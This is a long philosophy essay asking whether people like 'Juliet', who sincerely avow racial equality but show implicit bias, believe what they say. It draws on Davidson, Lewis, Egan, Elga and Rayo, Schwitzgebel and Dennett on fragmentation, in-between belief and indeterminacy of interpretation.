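Levy agrees that implicit attitudes are more than associations, but thinks they figure in too few inferences to be beliefs. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he calls them "patchy endorsements". He counts them as endorsements because they represent something as true, whether or not the person approves of having them.

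Some of Levy's best evidence comes from a later version of the sugar experiment. *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports that people were somewhat reluctant to consume sugar even when it was labeled "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison". Levy infers that the processes behind this reluctance ignore the word "not". Anyone who believed the label would conclude that the sugar was safe.

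Levy also cites an experiment by Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji. Participants learned that members of one imaginary group mostly behaved well and members of another mostly behaved badly. The experimenters then told some participants that the two groups had been mixed up. These participants changed their stated opinions of the groups, but their implicit attitudes stayed the same. In another study, children watched a video in which other children said things about a Pokémon character that the viewers knew to be false. The viewers rejected these statements, but their implicit attitudes still shifted to match what they had heard.

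Mandelbaum has replies to some of this. According to Berger, Mandelbaum cites the same experiment by Gregg and colleagues as evidence for his own view, because participants could acquire implicit attitudes just by supposing something about a group. An attitude can also be a belief even if it survives a correction. The participants who sorted suicide notes kept their opinions of their own ability after the experimenters admitted that the feedback was fake, and nobody denies that those opinions were beliefs. And if people automatically believe whatever they take in and need effort to reject it, as Porot and Mandelbaum propose, someone who reads "not poison" may believe "poison" before the "not" has any effect. It is harder for Mandelbaum to explain why the correction immediately changed participants' stated opinions but not their implicit attitudes, if both were beliefs about the same groups.

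If implicit attitudes are beliefs, we might also expect people to know about them, since people usually know what they believe. In *The representational structure of implicit attitudes* (2025), Patronnikov defends the belief view against this objection by arguing that people often find out what they believe by making a judgment, and that implicit attitudes are beliefs without the matching judgment. This would explain why Juliet cannot discover her bias by Evans's method, which reveals only what she judges.

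Juliet could still discover her bias in other ways. Berger cites a study in which people predicted their own IAT results quite well, so implicit attitudes are not completely hidden from the people who have them. He compares this to learning from a psychiatrist that you blame your father for all your problems. You may come to accept that you have this belief, but you know it by inference, much as you might learn from a doctor that you have liver disease. Juliet may know about her bias in this way, and admitting to it would not be the same as avowing it.

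Levy shows moderate bias on the IAT, and wrote *Am I A Racist?* partly to find out what that implied about him. He concludes that it would be very misleading to call him a racist, because he sincerely rejects racism and his implicit attitudes fall short of beliefs. But he thinks it would also be misleading to say, without qualification, that he is not one.

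## Can one person believe both a claim and its denial?

If Juliet's bias is a belief, as Mandelbaum thinks, she seems to believe that the races are equally intelligent and also that they are not. This looks impossible if believers must be largely rational. Davidson knew that people deceive themselves and act against their better judgment, and in three essays from the 1980s he tried to explain how a rational creature could do either.

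Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" borrows an example from Freud. A man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and returns it to the path. Each step makes sense given what he believes and wants. But suppose that on the tram he also decided that going back was not worth the time and trouble, and then went back anyway. The danger to other walkers still explains why he went, but not why he acted against his own judgment that he had better reasons to stay on the tram.

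Socrates held that nobody knowingly does what they think is worse, so the man must have been ignorant of something. Others blame a passion that overpowers the will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. Davidson rejects both explanations because the man knows what he is doing and does it intentionally. On his account, the man's wish to move the branch is one of the reasons he weighs on the tram, and it is outweighed. But the wish also makes him ignore his principle that he should do what he judges best overall. Wanting to move a branch is no reason to reject that principle, so one mental state has caused another without being a reason for it.

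One person's wish often causes another's without being a reason for it. Davidson imagines growing a beautiful flower to lure you into his garden. You see it, want a closer look and come in. His wish caused yours, but it was not your reason for coming, and you may never have known about it. He suggests that parts of a single mind can affect each other in the same way. Each part is a body of beliefs, desires and other attitudes that fit together better than the person's attitudes do as a whole. The parts are not little people, and they can share most of their contents.

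### Carlos and the bald man

"Deception and Division" describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has said discouraging things. He knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm, but he realizes that his evidence as a whole points to another failure. The thought is painful, so he dwells on the encouraging evidence, without forgetting the rest, until he believes that he will pass. According to Davidson, Carlos still knows that he will probably fail, and this painful thought sustains his belief that he will pass by making him keep focusing on the encouraging evidence.

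David Pears and Kent Bach thought that a successful self-deceiver would forget the unwelcome evidence, or stop believing that it outweighed the rest. Davidson replied that such a person's state of mind would then be consistent, with no irrationality left to explain. He allowed that the disagreement might be partly about which cases to call self-deception.

In the most extreme cases, a person believes both a claim and its denial. Davidson compares four statements about a man, D:

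1. D thinks he is bald.
2. D thinks he isn't bald.
3. D thinks he both is and isn't bald.
4. D doesn't think he is bald.

Davidson thinks a person, D, can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald. This would be impossible if believing that he is not bald implied not believing that he is bald, but Davidson denies that it does. He also denies that someone with both beliefs must believe the contradiction "I am bald and not bald". Nothing D could say or do would be good enough evidence that he believed something so obviously contradictory. If he said those words, we would suppose that his hair was thinning. D can hold both beliefs only as long as he does not put them together. He can't make a habit of this, because we would doubt that someone who never put two beliefs together understood the word "and".

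Davidson concludes that a boundary separates D's two beliefs. He admits that this is in tension with the principle of charity, under which an interpreter looks for consistency. If we explain irrationality too well, it becomes "a concealed form of rationality", and if we find too much of it, we lose our grounds for ascribing any beliefs. He calls such boundaries "conceptual aids" that nobody discovers by introspection, and he draws one wherever a person keeps obviously conflicting beliefs apart. So saying that a boundary keeps Carlos's beliefs apart explains very little. We would learn more from knowing when he acts on each belief.

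### Lewis's two maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis says he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Even if the street and the railway were each turned 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart, so his three beliefs could not all be true.

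In standard logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, but Lewis clearly did not believe everything. He explained that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never reasoned from a mixture of the two. When he put them together, he immediately concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

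Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines Lewis being asked the way north. On Nassau Street, he would point at right angles to the street. On the train, he would point along the track. Egan argues that Lewis acted on one consistent picture of Princeton in some places and on another elsewhere. A single inconsistent picture could not explain his behavior, because he never acted like someone who thought the town was geometrically impossible. He did not choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries.

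Fragments can also explain lapses like Ben's. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the power. The friend decided to check email instead, and went upstairs to turn on the computer. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity. On Egan's account, the friend had added the power cut to the beliefs used for thinking about the television, but not to those used for thinking about the computer.

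A mind can be fragmented without being defective. Someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need to have their beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick ready for use. Egan also argues that if one of our ways of forming beliefs is unreliable, it may be better to keep the beliefs it produces separate from our others.

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden. If you ask how he knows her, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. But if you ask for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't recall it. If we say that Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer the second question. If we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can't answer the first. Elga and Rayo therefore propose describing such minds with an access table, which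 lists the information a person can use for each kind of question or task.

### What Juliet believes while mowing the lawn

The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom thinks that some people who seem to half-believe something have a degree of confidence that changes with the situation. If Juliet is one of them, she believes in equality during a debate and stops believing in it when she looks over her class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence. We don't need to know what Juliet is doing at the moment to say what she believes, as we would to say whether she is jogging.

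Rowbottom might reply that she has no belief on the subject until something brings it up. Elga and Rayo consider a similar reply about Jack, and ask what in his mind beforehand lets him answer the question about Beatrice so quickly. If it is that he has memories he can recall for some questions but not others, this is already a version of their proposal. The shifting view also has trouble when Juliet's two attitudes operate at once. Schwitzgebel imagines her giving too low a mark to a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

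Brie Gertler thinks that people in such cases hold both beliefs, so Juliet would have both on the lawn as well as in the classroom. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless we add in what respects she believes each. He compares it to calling a computer both reliable and unreliable, when saying that it crashes after printing would be much more helpful. He also thinks that Gertler's view can't be strictly true, because fully believing a claim means having most of the reactions typical of that belief, and nobody could have most of the reactions typical of believing both a claim and its denial. That objection depends on his dispositionalism. A representationalist can say that Juliet has stored both claims, but has to show that each is connected well enough with the rest of her thinking to count as a belief.

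Elga and Rayo have an objection that does not depend on any theory of belief. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. We could say that each witness believes the criminal had a beard and also believes he didn't. Yet the police would get different suspects from the two witnesses' line-ups. Saying that a witness believes both may be true, but it leaves out what we most need to know, which is which description she will act on in each task.

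An access table for Juliet, whom Elga and Rayo include among their examples, might begin like this:

| Task | What Juliet goes by |
|---|---|
| Debating race and intelligence | The races are equally intelligent |
| Assessing the conclusion of a student's essay on equality | The races are equally intelligent |
| Deciding how good a black student's essay is | Black students are less likely to be bright |
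| Choosing between job applicants | Black applicants are less likely to be bright |

The table describes Juliet equally well on the lawn and at work, just as a similar table would describe the witness sitting at home. It also allows for her doing two of these things at once. Egan gives a parallel example from Robert Stalnaker, in which a man plays expert chess while sincerely giving his friends terrible chess advice.

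But the table does not settle whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. Elga and Rayo decided against saying that people believe whatever they can use for at least one task. They would ascribe a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that we expect from someone who has it. Juliet's table predicts that she will argue for equal intelligence but not that she will give fair marks, so it may not predict enough for them to ascribe either that belief or its denial to her.

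Lewis changed his mind as soon as he put his beliefs together, whereas Juliet may know all about her conflict and still be unable to end it. Davidson thought that nobody could survey both sides of a boundary in the mind without erasing it, so he would have trouble explaining how Juliet's survives. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) explain it better in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. They propose that a mind can keep copies of the same belief in several fragments, so that correcting one copy leaves the others as they were. They cite experiments in which people's implicit bias fell and then returned after a short delay. We should expect this if there are copies, though a habit that has only been interrupted might return too.

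### What separates one fragment from another?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that fragments correspond to anything psychologists have found in the mind. There is good evidence that memories about animals and tools belong to different systems. But people can also fail to connect beliefs within the same system. Someone might believe that octopuses have eight legs and are not arachnids, and also that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus could remind her of what she knows about octopuses without reminding her of the general belief. If each such failure requires a boundary between fragments, the boundaries won't match the divisions psychologists have found. Ordinary facts about memory may be enough to explain these failures, because what people recall depends on the cues they get. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may recall it on seeing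 the letters "Sal".

Norby also argues that fragments explain nothing. Suppose we say that people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. If "active" only means that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding what the person does, we have said that people act on a belief when they act on it. We could find out which situations make a person act on which beliefs, but then those findings would explain the behavior, not the fragments. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* makes a related argument about cases like Juliet's. If beliefs are dispositions, talk of fragments merely redescribes the conflict. If they are stored representations, we can explain the conflict by which ones she can access, without mentioning fragments.

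Bendaña and Mandelbaum reply with a theory that experiments could refute. They treat fragments as separate stores of information. Two conflicting beliefs in the same store trigger an attempt to remove the conflict, but conflicting beliefs in different stores need not. People's responses should therefore sometimes change with irrelevant features of their surroundings. The best-known example comes from conditioning, where a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then hears the bell without food in a second room until it stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again, and humans show the same effect.

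This would be surprising if the dog had only one record and had corrected it. But salivating at a bell may not involve a belief, and Norby could treat the first room as just another reminder. The claim that people remove conflicts within a store offers a better test of the theory, because it does not follow from the facts about reminders. To test it, psychologists would need a way to tell which beliefs share a store before seeing which conflicts people remove.

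Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two aliens with completely different brains have the same information available for the same task, so they do not claim that the rows of an access table match parts of the mind. In their view, a table explains behaviour by showing that a great many separate reactions fit a simple pattern. This is a more modest explanation than a mechanism would give, but it is more than a redescription if the pattern lets us predict reactions we haven't yet seen.

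Elga and Rayo's rule also helps with another of Norby's objections. You tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know his tooth isn't gold, but I act as if it were to keep the conversation moving. If acting on a claim in some situation were enough for belief, I would believe that the tooth is gold. Under the rule I don't, because acting this way for a few minutes is only a tiny part of what we would expect from someone who thought it was gold.

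People can fail to put information together for reasons other than fragmentation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a player who overlooks an easy checkmate, which he regards as a problem of access rather than ignorance. He finds fragments more promising here than a rival model that uses impossible situations, but calls them a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another account of such limits, based on how people process what they represent. For example, a chess player can have the whole board in view but not have worked out what follows.

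### Does the rationality constraint still exclude anything?

Egan warns that if we may add fragments freely, we can find beliefs to fit any behaviour. Imagine an animal that comes to a fork in a path each morning and turns left or right at random. We could say that it always wants food, and that on some mornings it believes the food is on the left and on others that it is on the right. With a separate fragment for each morning, every turn is perfectly rational. This method would fit all 1,024 possible sequences of turns over ten mornings, but it would not help us predict the turn on the eleventh. We could also count Ludwig's woman with the gun in the drawer as rational, however incoherent she became, by giving her a new fragment for every remark and movement. Davidson's claim that believers must be largely rational would then rule out no behaviour.

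One reply is that a fragment can't be that small. Davidson held that Carlos's two beliefs about the test each belong to the same vast network of beliefs about tests and related matters. Otherwise they would not be about the same thing and could not contradict each other. So we can't credit the animal with a fragment consisting of a single belief about food. But this limits only the fragments' size, not their number. We could still attribute to the woman ten thousand complete pictures of the world, each differing from the next in one detail.

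Elga and Rayo limit the number of rows by requiring a good access table to account for as much of a person's behaviour as possible while remaining reasonably systematic. If the animal turned left on every dry morning and right on every wet one, a table with two rows would cover a whole year and predict tomorrow's turn. No short table does this for an animal that turns at random, or for the woman once her behaviour has lost all pattern, so the constraint still excludes them. Elga and Rayo don't say exactly how much accuracy we should give up for a simpler table. They also leave open whether one table is right or only more useful than others. If it is only more useful, we have a good rule for interpreters, but we still need an argument that nothing could have beliefs without fitting it.

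Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory would limit the number of fragments in another way, because it treats them as real parts of the mind, so we couldn't posit more than a person actually has. But the theory treats the consistency of each fragment as an empirical fact about human minds, whereas Davidson wanted rationality to be part of what belief is.

People whose beliefs are fragmented are still expected to think clearly. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga assume that a divided thinker is coherent enough for obvious logical facts to become available as their attention shifts. They conclude that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that make their minds more unified, though not to see every consequence of what they believe. Lewis had beliefs about Princeton while his mind was divided on the subject, but he would have been at fault if he had noticed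 the conflict and ignored it.

The constraint that survives is weaker than the one Davidson seemed to want in his early papers. It requires a believer to have substantial bodies of belief that each make sense internally, and to move between them in some regular way, but those bodies of belief can conflict about a great deal. Someone could hold one set of religious and political beliefs on weekdays and the opposite beliefs at weekends. Egan asks how far such a division could go before we had to say that two thinkers were taking turns with one body, and he sees no easy way to draw the line. Juliet is far from that point, because whether she is debating or marking, she has the same memories and plans, and the same beliefs about almost everything except how clever her students are likely to be.

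## When the evidence conflicts, is there a fact about what the person believes?

An access table for Juliet can list what she relies on in every task and still leave open whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent. There may be a further fact that would settle this. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views. On one, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have caught a virus. Observers may have to guess, but the answer is inside the person. On the other, it is more like asking whether someone has style or talent. People who have seen everything a dancer has done can still disagree about her talent, and a brain scan would probably not show which of them was right.

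If belief is like talent, there may be no fact about what Juliet believes, either because the word "believes" is too vague for her case to have an answer or because two complete interpretations of her fit the evidence equally well.

### Having half of what a believer has

Schwitzgebel bases his case for vagueness on his view that a belief is a cluster of dispositions, since people often have only part of a cluster. In one of his examples, Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. An employer could call her honest, and a friend might warn a new boyfriend that she isn't. A careful speaker would say what she is honest about and what she isn't. Adding a yes or no about whether she is honest would then give no more information about her.

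Schwitzgebel thinks we should treat Juliet the same way. She has many of the dispositions of someone who believes in equal intelligence, but lacks many others. He calls her state an in-between belief, and recommends describing her dispositions in detail without affirming or denying that she has the belief.

He argues that the other three accounts of belief also allow for in-between states. A state can have only some of the effects that functionalists look for, and behaviour can fit an interpretation well, badly or anywhere in between. Representationalists can allow for such states too, even though a sentence is either in the "belief box" or not, because a representation can play only part of the role that the box stands for. This shows that any of the four theories can have in-between cases, but not that Juliet is one of them, since a functionalist could hold that avowal is by far the most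 important effect of belief.

Not every mismatch puts a person in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel accepts that someone trembling on a glass floor still believes it will hold, because only a narrow range of their reactions conflicts with that belief and there is some excuse for those that do. Ben's state may also change over time. When he reads the email, all his dispositions may briefly fit the belief that the bridge is closed, so that he fully believes it. A little later, they conflict again.

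### Scoring Juliet

A question about what someone believes can have no answer even when we know everything relevant. To illustrate this with a small calculation, suppose we score people from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble a typical believer in four areas: what they say, how they reason when they reflect, how they act, and how they feel and react on the spot. Juliet scores 1 for what she says about equality, 0.8 for her reasoning, 0.2 for her actions and 0 for her reactions.

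To get a total, we have to decide how much each area matters. One reasonable weighting favours words and reasoning (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), another treats all four areas equally (0.25 each), and a third favours conduct (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3). On the first weighting, Juliet's total is

(0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.68.

We count a person as believing a claim, on a given weighting, if their total is at least 0.6. A verdict is determinate only if it is the same on all three weightings.

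| Person and claim | Scores | Favouring words | Equal weights | Favouring conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet: the races are equally intelligent | 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | Indeterminate |
| Juliet: they are not | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 | Indeterminate |
| Undecided colleague: the races are equally intelligent | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Does not believe |
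| Visitor: the glass floor is safe | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.69 | Believes |

The undecided colleague has a credence of 0.5. She hedges when she speaks, draws no conclusions either way, and would be mildly surprised by strong evidence on either side. If we weight the four areas equally, she and Juliet both total 0.5. Changing the weights would change Juliet's total, which averages very different scores, but not the colleague's, because she has the same score in each area. It is a definite fact that the colleague hasn't made up her mind.

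Depending on the weighting, Juliet counts as believing in equality, in inequality or in neither. She never counts as believing both, because I have assumed that whatever fits one claim fails to fit the other, so her two totals always add up to 1 and cannot both reach 0.6. This result matches Schwitzgebel's view that nobody can fully believe a claim and its denial.

The scores are invented, and the cut-off is as vague as the word "believes". If we raised the cut-off to 0.7, the visitor would fall just short on the third weighting and become indeterminate, while Juliet would fall short on all three and determinately believe neither claim. If we allowed both cut-offs, the verdict on each of them would depend on which cut-off and weighting we chose, so both would be indeterminate. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect to find sharp lines. He is willing to give up the rule that every claim is either true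 or false, but he also suggests a way to keep it. We could count only clear cases as belief. Then it would be false that Juliet believes in equality, false that she believes the opposite, and true that she in-between believes each. Some people would still be on the border between believing and in-between believing.

### Why not let the avowal decide?

Intellectualists would reject two of the three weightings. If only words and considered judgment counted, Juliet would clearly believe in equality. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues on practical grounds against using "belief" this way.

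His example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. Daniel tips generously and argues the point with his conservative uncle. But he spontaneously defers to doctors and engineers, and never to waiters. When he tells a man clearing tables at a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds forced to both of them. Daniel would think it rude if a shabby customer in a department store interrupted a well-dressed one, but he would hardly notice the reverse.

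Schwitzgebel thinks the facts allow us to classify Daniel in more than one way, just as they may allow us either to call a fetus a "person" or not to. In such cases, he says, we should ask which classification serves us best. Because "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, he thinks we should use it for the most important thing it could reasonably stand for, which in his view is how people live in general, including what they take for granted. We can use "judgment" for what they endorse on reflection.

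He gives three reasons for this choice. It expresses the conviction that saying the right things is not enough, and it keeps philosophers interested in the whole of life. It also makes it harder to think too well of ourselves. Daniel, for example, would have to consider how he treats waiters before saying what he believes.

Schwitzgebel admits that this has a drawback. We use belief talk both to report what people would say and to predict what they will do. Usually the two uses agree. If you believe that class starts at two, you will say so and turn up at two. But if someone asks Daniel whether he believes the poor deserve equal respect and he answers "It's complicated", they will think he has doubts about the poor, when he is actually describing a conflict in himself.

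The argument works only if the facts leave open whether Daniel has the belief. If he definitely had it, pointing out that denying it was good for his character would not help. Schwitzgebel also calls it a conjecture that his usage would make people examine themselves more honestly. Intellectualists could keep their own usage and also tell people to watch their habits, which he thinks is probably what Gendler intended with her notion of alief. He has no objection to this in principle but guesses that it would work less well. At most, then, he gives us a reason to consider conduct when we weigh the evidence. He doesn't show that people who give more weight to words are misusing "belief".

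### Two thermometers and two interpreters

The idea of equally good rival interpretations comes from Quine. In his example, one translator takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit". Another suspects that the speaker's people think only in terms of parts, and translates it as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's reactions to rabbits fit both translations. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right.

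Davidson agreed that different interpretations could fit equally well, but found this much less alarming. Suppose one interpreter takes "Rome" to stand for Rome. Another takes it to stand for an area a hundred miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. Both interpretations make "Rome is a city in Italy" true in exactly the same circumstances. Davidson compared them to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody infers that one thermometer is wrong or that temperature isn't real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took meaning to be whatever all the adequate interpretations have in common.

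Indeterminacy of this kind doesn't help with Juliet, because two interpreters who differed only in this way would agree about when she accepts each sentence and what she does next. In another of Davidson's examples, which has more to do with belief, a man calls emeralds "blue". We can say that he uses the word to mean green and is right about emeralds, or that he means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either, as long as she stuck to it. Supposing that Juliet uses "equally intelligent" to mean "entitled to equal treatment" wouldn't make her consistent, because she doesn't treat her students equally either. We would also have to reinterpret many of her other words, since she bases her claim on research into intelligence.

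In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) called the comparison with temperature flawed. Changing the temperature scale never changes the prediction about whether the pond will freeze, but he thought that two good interpretations of a person could lead to different predictions about what she would do. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret Ella as having broadly the same beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

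If Ella does kill herself, Brown seems to have understood her better. But both men expected to make some mistakes. When Brown wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster, he treated the mistake as noise, a detail his interpretation didn't try to capture. Jones can treat his own mistake the same way. Suppose that out of a hundred predictions, both are right 60 times, both are wrong 10 times, and each is right 15 times when the other is wrong, so each has a success rate of 75%. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own interpretation.

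Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no deeper fact about which shows her real beliefs. A close look at her brain in the last seconds might have favoured Brown, but Brown would then have been predicting from physical details instead of her beliefs. Dennett still thinks we should reject an interpretation if its defender has to keep inventing excuses, for example that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

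Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak to capture our sense that beliefs are real, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how these patterns relate to anything physical. Ella is also imaginary, and Dennett gives no real case in which two such interpretations have remained equally good, so he shows only that this could happen if beliefs are patterns in behaviour.

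Juliet differs from Ella because her behaviour follows a pattern. The interpretation on which she believes in equality predicts her well when she is debating, and the opposite one predicts her well when she is marking. The two interpreters could therefore combine their methods and predict her better than either did alone. They would end up with something like the access table and agree about everything she was going to do. If they still wondered whether to call her a believer in equality, that would be because of vagueness.

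### How charity can produce a tie

The principle of charity requires Davidson's interpreter to look for a consistent set of beliefs, so she can't combine interpretations however she likes. If she has to choose between saying that Juliet believes in equality and saying that Juliet believes the opposite, she may find that neither interpretation is better.

Two of the principles that Lewis added to radical interpretation show why. Under the first, an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give a person good reasons for what they do. Under the second, the interpreter should assume that people assert only what they think very probably true. If Juliet believes in equality, her assertions are truthful but she has no good reason to mark as she does. If she believes the opposite, her marking makes sense but she keeps asserting something she thinks is false.

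We can reuse the scores in the table to measure how much sense each interpretation makes of Juliet. With equal weights, both interpretations score 0.5, so neither makes more sense of her than the other. An interpreter who has ruled out contradictory beliefs can't ascribe both. If having a belief just consists in the best interpretation ascribing it to you, nothing settles which of the two beliefs Juliet has.

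This tie arises even though the interpreter has settled on a single, precise weighting, and a few more fairly marked essays would break it. Those essays would not settle Juliet's place in the table, because the different weightings would still give different results for her. The table measures only how closely Juliet resembles a typical believer, just as we might measure how closely Villia resembles a typical honest person, so it does not assume that believers are rational. Someone who rejects every rationality constraint can therefore still say that there is no fact about what Juliet believes.

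Lewis was confident that two interpretations could not both satisfy all his principles perfectly and still ascribe radically different beliefs. If two seemed to, he thought, we must have overlooked a principle. He may be right, but no interpretation of Juliet satisfies his principles perfectly, so his claim gives us no reason to expect one interpretation of her to be better than all the others.

### Does the in-between view leave something unexplained?

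Juliet keeps saying that the races are equally intelligent, and Smithies and colleagues think the obvious explanation is that she believes it and is being sincere. They argue that if it is false or indeterminate that she believes it, we can no longer explain what she says. They allow that she also has beliefs that conflict with this one.

Schwitzgebel can explain Juliet's assertions by her judgments. He suggests that sincerity might require only that a speaker judge what she says to be true, and Juliet always does. Her lasting disposition to make this judgment explains why she says the same thing year after year. Some dispositions in a cluster can explain behavior without the others. If Villia returns a lost wallet, her honesty about money explains why, whether or not we would call her an honest person.

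Smithies and colleagues would reply that a lasting disposition to feel convinced is already a belief. If so, both sides agree about what makes Juliet speak as she does and disagree about what to call it. Their account also has trouble explaining her marking. Juliet feels convinced only of things about individuals, such as that this applicant isn't very bright, and never that black people in general are less intelligent. Something must explain why these convictions all show the same bias. If Smithies and colleagues can explain that without a general belief, Schwitzgebel may be able to explain her assertions without one too.

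Cristina Borgoni objected in 2016 that the in-between view misses Juliet's irrationality. Borgoni ascribes contradictory beliefs to people in this position, and having contradictory beliefs is plainly a fault. It is less clear what is wrong with being halfway between believing something and not believing it, because neither the undecided colleague nor a man on the border between tall and not tall is irrational.

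But on Schwitzgebel's account, a sincere judgment rationally requires a person to change the habits that conflict with it, and Juliet's habits haven't changed. We can criticize her for that without first deciding what she believes. Borgoni is right that calling Juliet "in between" doesn't convey this criticism by itself, since people can be in between without any such conflict. The criticism has to come from the detailed description of Juliet that Schwitzgebel asks for.

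### Could a stored representation settle it?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum identify beliefs with stored representations, so scores like those in the table can only be evidence of what someone believes. On their view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent if she has stored that claim in the right way, and something like fragmentation explains why it doesn't guide her marking.

Schwitzgebel replies that storing a representation is not enough for belief, since the early stages of vision represent many things that nobody believes. The representation must also be connected with the rest of a person's thinking, and it may have only some of the connections it needs.

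It is also uncertain whether minds contain such neatly stored claims. Dennett illustrates this with a picture of black and white stripes with some stray dots. One program might draw perfect stripes and then scatter stray dots over them. Another might start with black dots loosely bunched around certain points, then pick small groups of dots at random and turn each group the colour of its majority until edges appeared. The results could look very similar. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were like the perfect stripes, with clear sentences in the head behind people's untidy behaviour. Dennett suspected there were no such sentences, and that beliefs seem sharply defined because we describe them in separate words.

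If Fodor was right, psychologists might one day find the egalitarian claim stored in Juliet's mind. They might also find its denial, and would then have to decide how well connected each had to be to count as a belief. A psychological law could help, such as one saying that only genuine beliefs cause the discomfort of cognitive dissonance. Such a law might give a clear answer about Juliet even though everyday usage doesn't. But discomfort comes in degrees, so some people might still fall between believing and not believing.

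### Belief or preference?

The scores in the table are based on the assumption that the low marks Juliet gives are related to her beliefs. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question this. A man who keeps hiring men may be fully convinced that women are just as able but feel more comfortable around men. Similarly, Juliet might believe in equality but prefer white students, and think more highly of people she likes. Or she might keep her preferences out of her marking and be ambivalent about whether the races are equally intelligent.

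We could check whether she also overrates people she likes when race isn't involved. Crane and Farkas think this kind of investigation will sometimes favour one explanation, but that Juliet's dispositions, even taken together, may not settle which is correct. If so, she is between belief and preference, as well as between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel's version of the case leaves less room for this, since her surprise at black students' good essays shows what she expected of them. But Crane and Farkas are right that many real people with biases may be harder to classify than Juliet.

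Crane and Farkas explain this by comparing the unconscious mind to a swamp. In a swamp, roots and rubbish are tangled together, unlike the separate threads and clear joints of the "web" of belief that philosophers often speak of. Pulling something out of a swamp may break or change it, and they think we do something similar when we put our attitudes into words. We make a simplified model of a tangle of dispositions, and even the division of that tangle into beliefs and desires is part of the model. *Patterns, noise, and Beliefs* (2019) defends a related view, that belief reports only describe what someone believes and never capture all of its detail.

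Crane and Farkas's main example is Sally, who is trying to work out what she thinks about the moral status of animals. She is certain that cows can suffer, but she can't accept that a cow's life matters as much as a person's, and her children like cheese. She sometimes buys milk from farms that claim to treat their animals well, but never looks into the details. After thinking it over, she might conclude that she doesn't really believe animals matter enough to change her habits. Or she might consider the same facts about herself and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas argue that there need not be a fact about whether she discovered what she already believed or just made up her mind.

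They don't think everything in the mind is like this. If you know the German word for "hope", it comes to mind when someone asks, and you plainly knew it already. But in cases like Sally's, asking people what they believe may help produce the belief they report. An avowal can then be sincere and still be weak evidence of the person's attitude the day before.

### Blaming someone who half-believes

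We can criticize Juliet's unfair marks and low expectations even if there is no fact about whether she believes in equality. A student with an unfair mark can fairly complain about it without knowing what she believes. Her low expectations are open to criticism because they conflict with her own judgment and with the essays she has read. But it would be a mistake to blame her as if she had considered the question and decided that black people were less intelligent.

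It is harder to say how much credit she deserves for her judgment. The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming held that people who really know what is right will do it, so those who say they know but fail to act deserve no credit for knowing. Schwitzgebel thinks sincere judgments may still deserve half credit or a quarter, especially if the person feels guilty about not living up to them.

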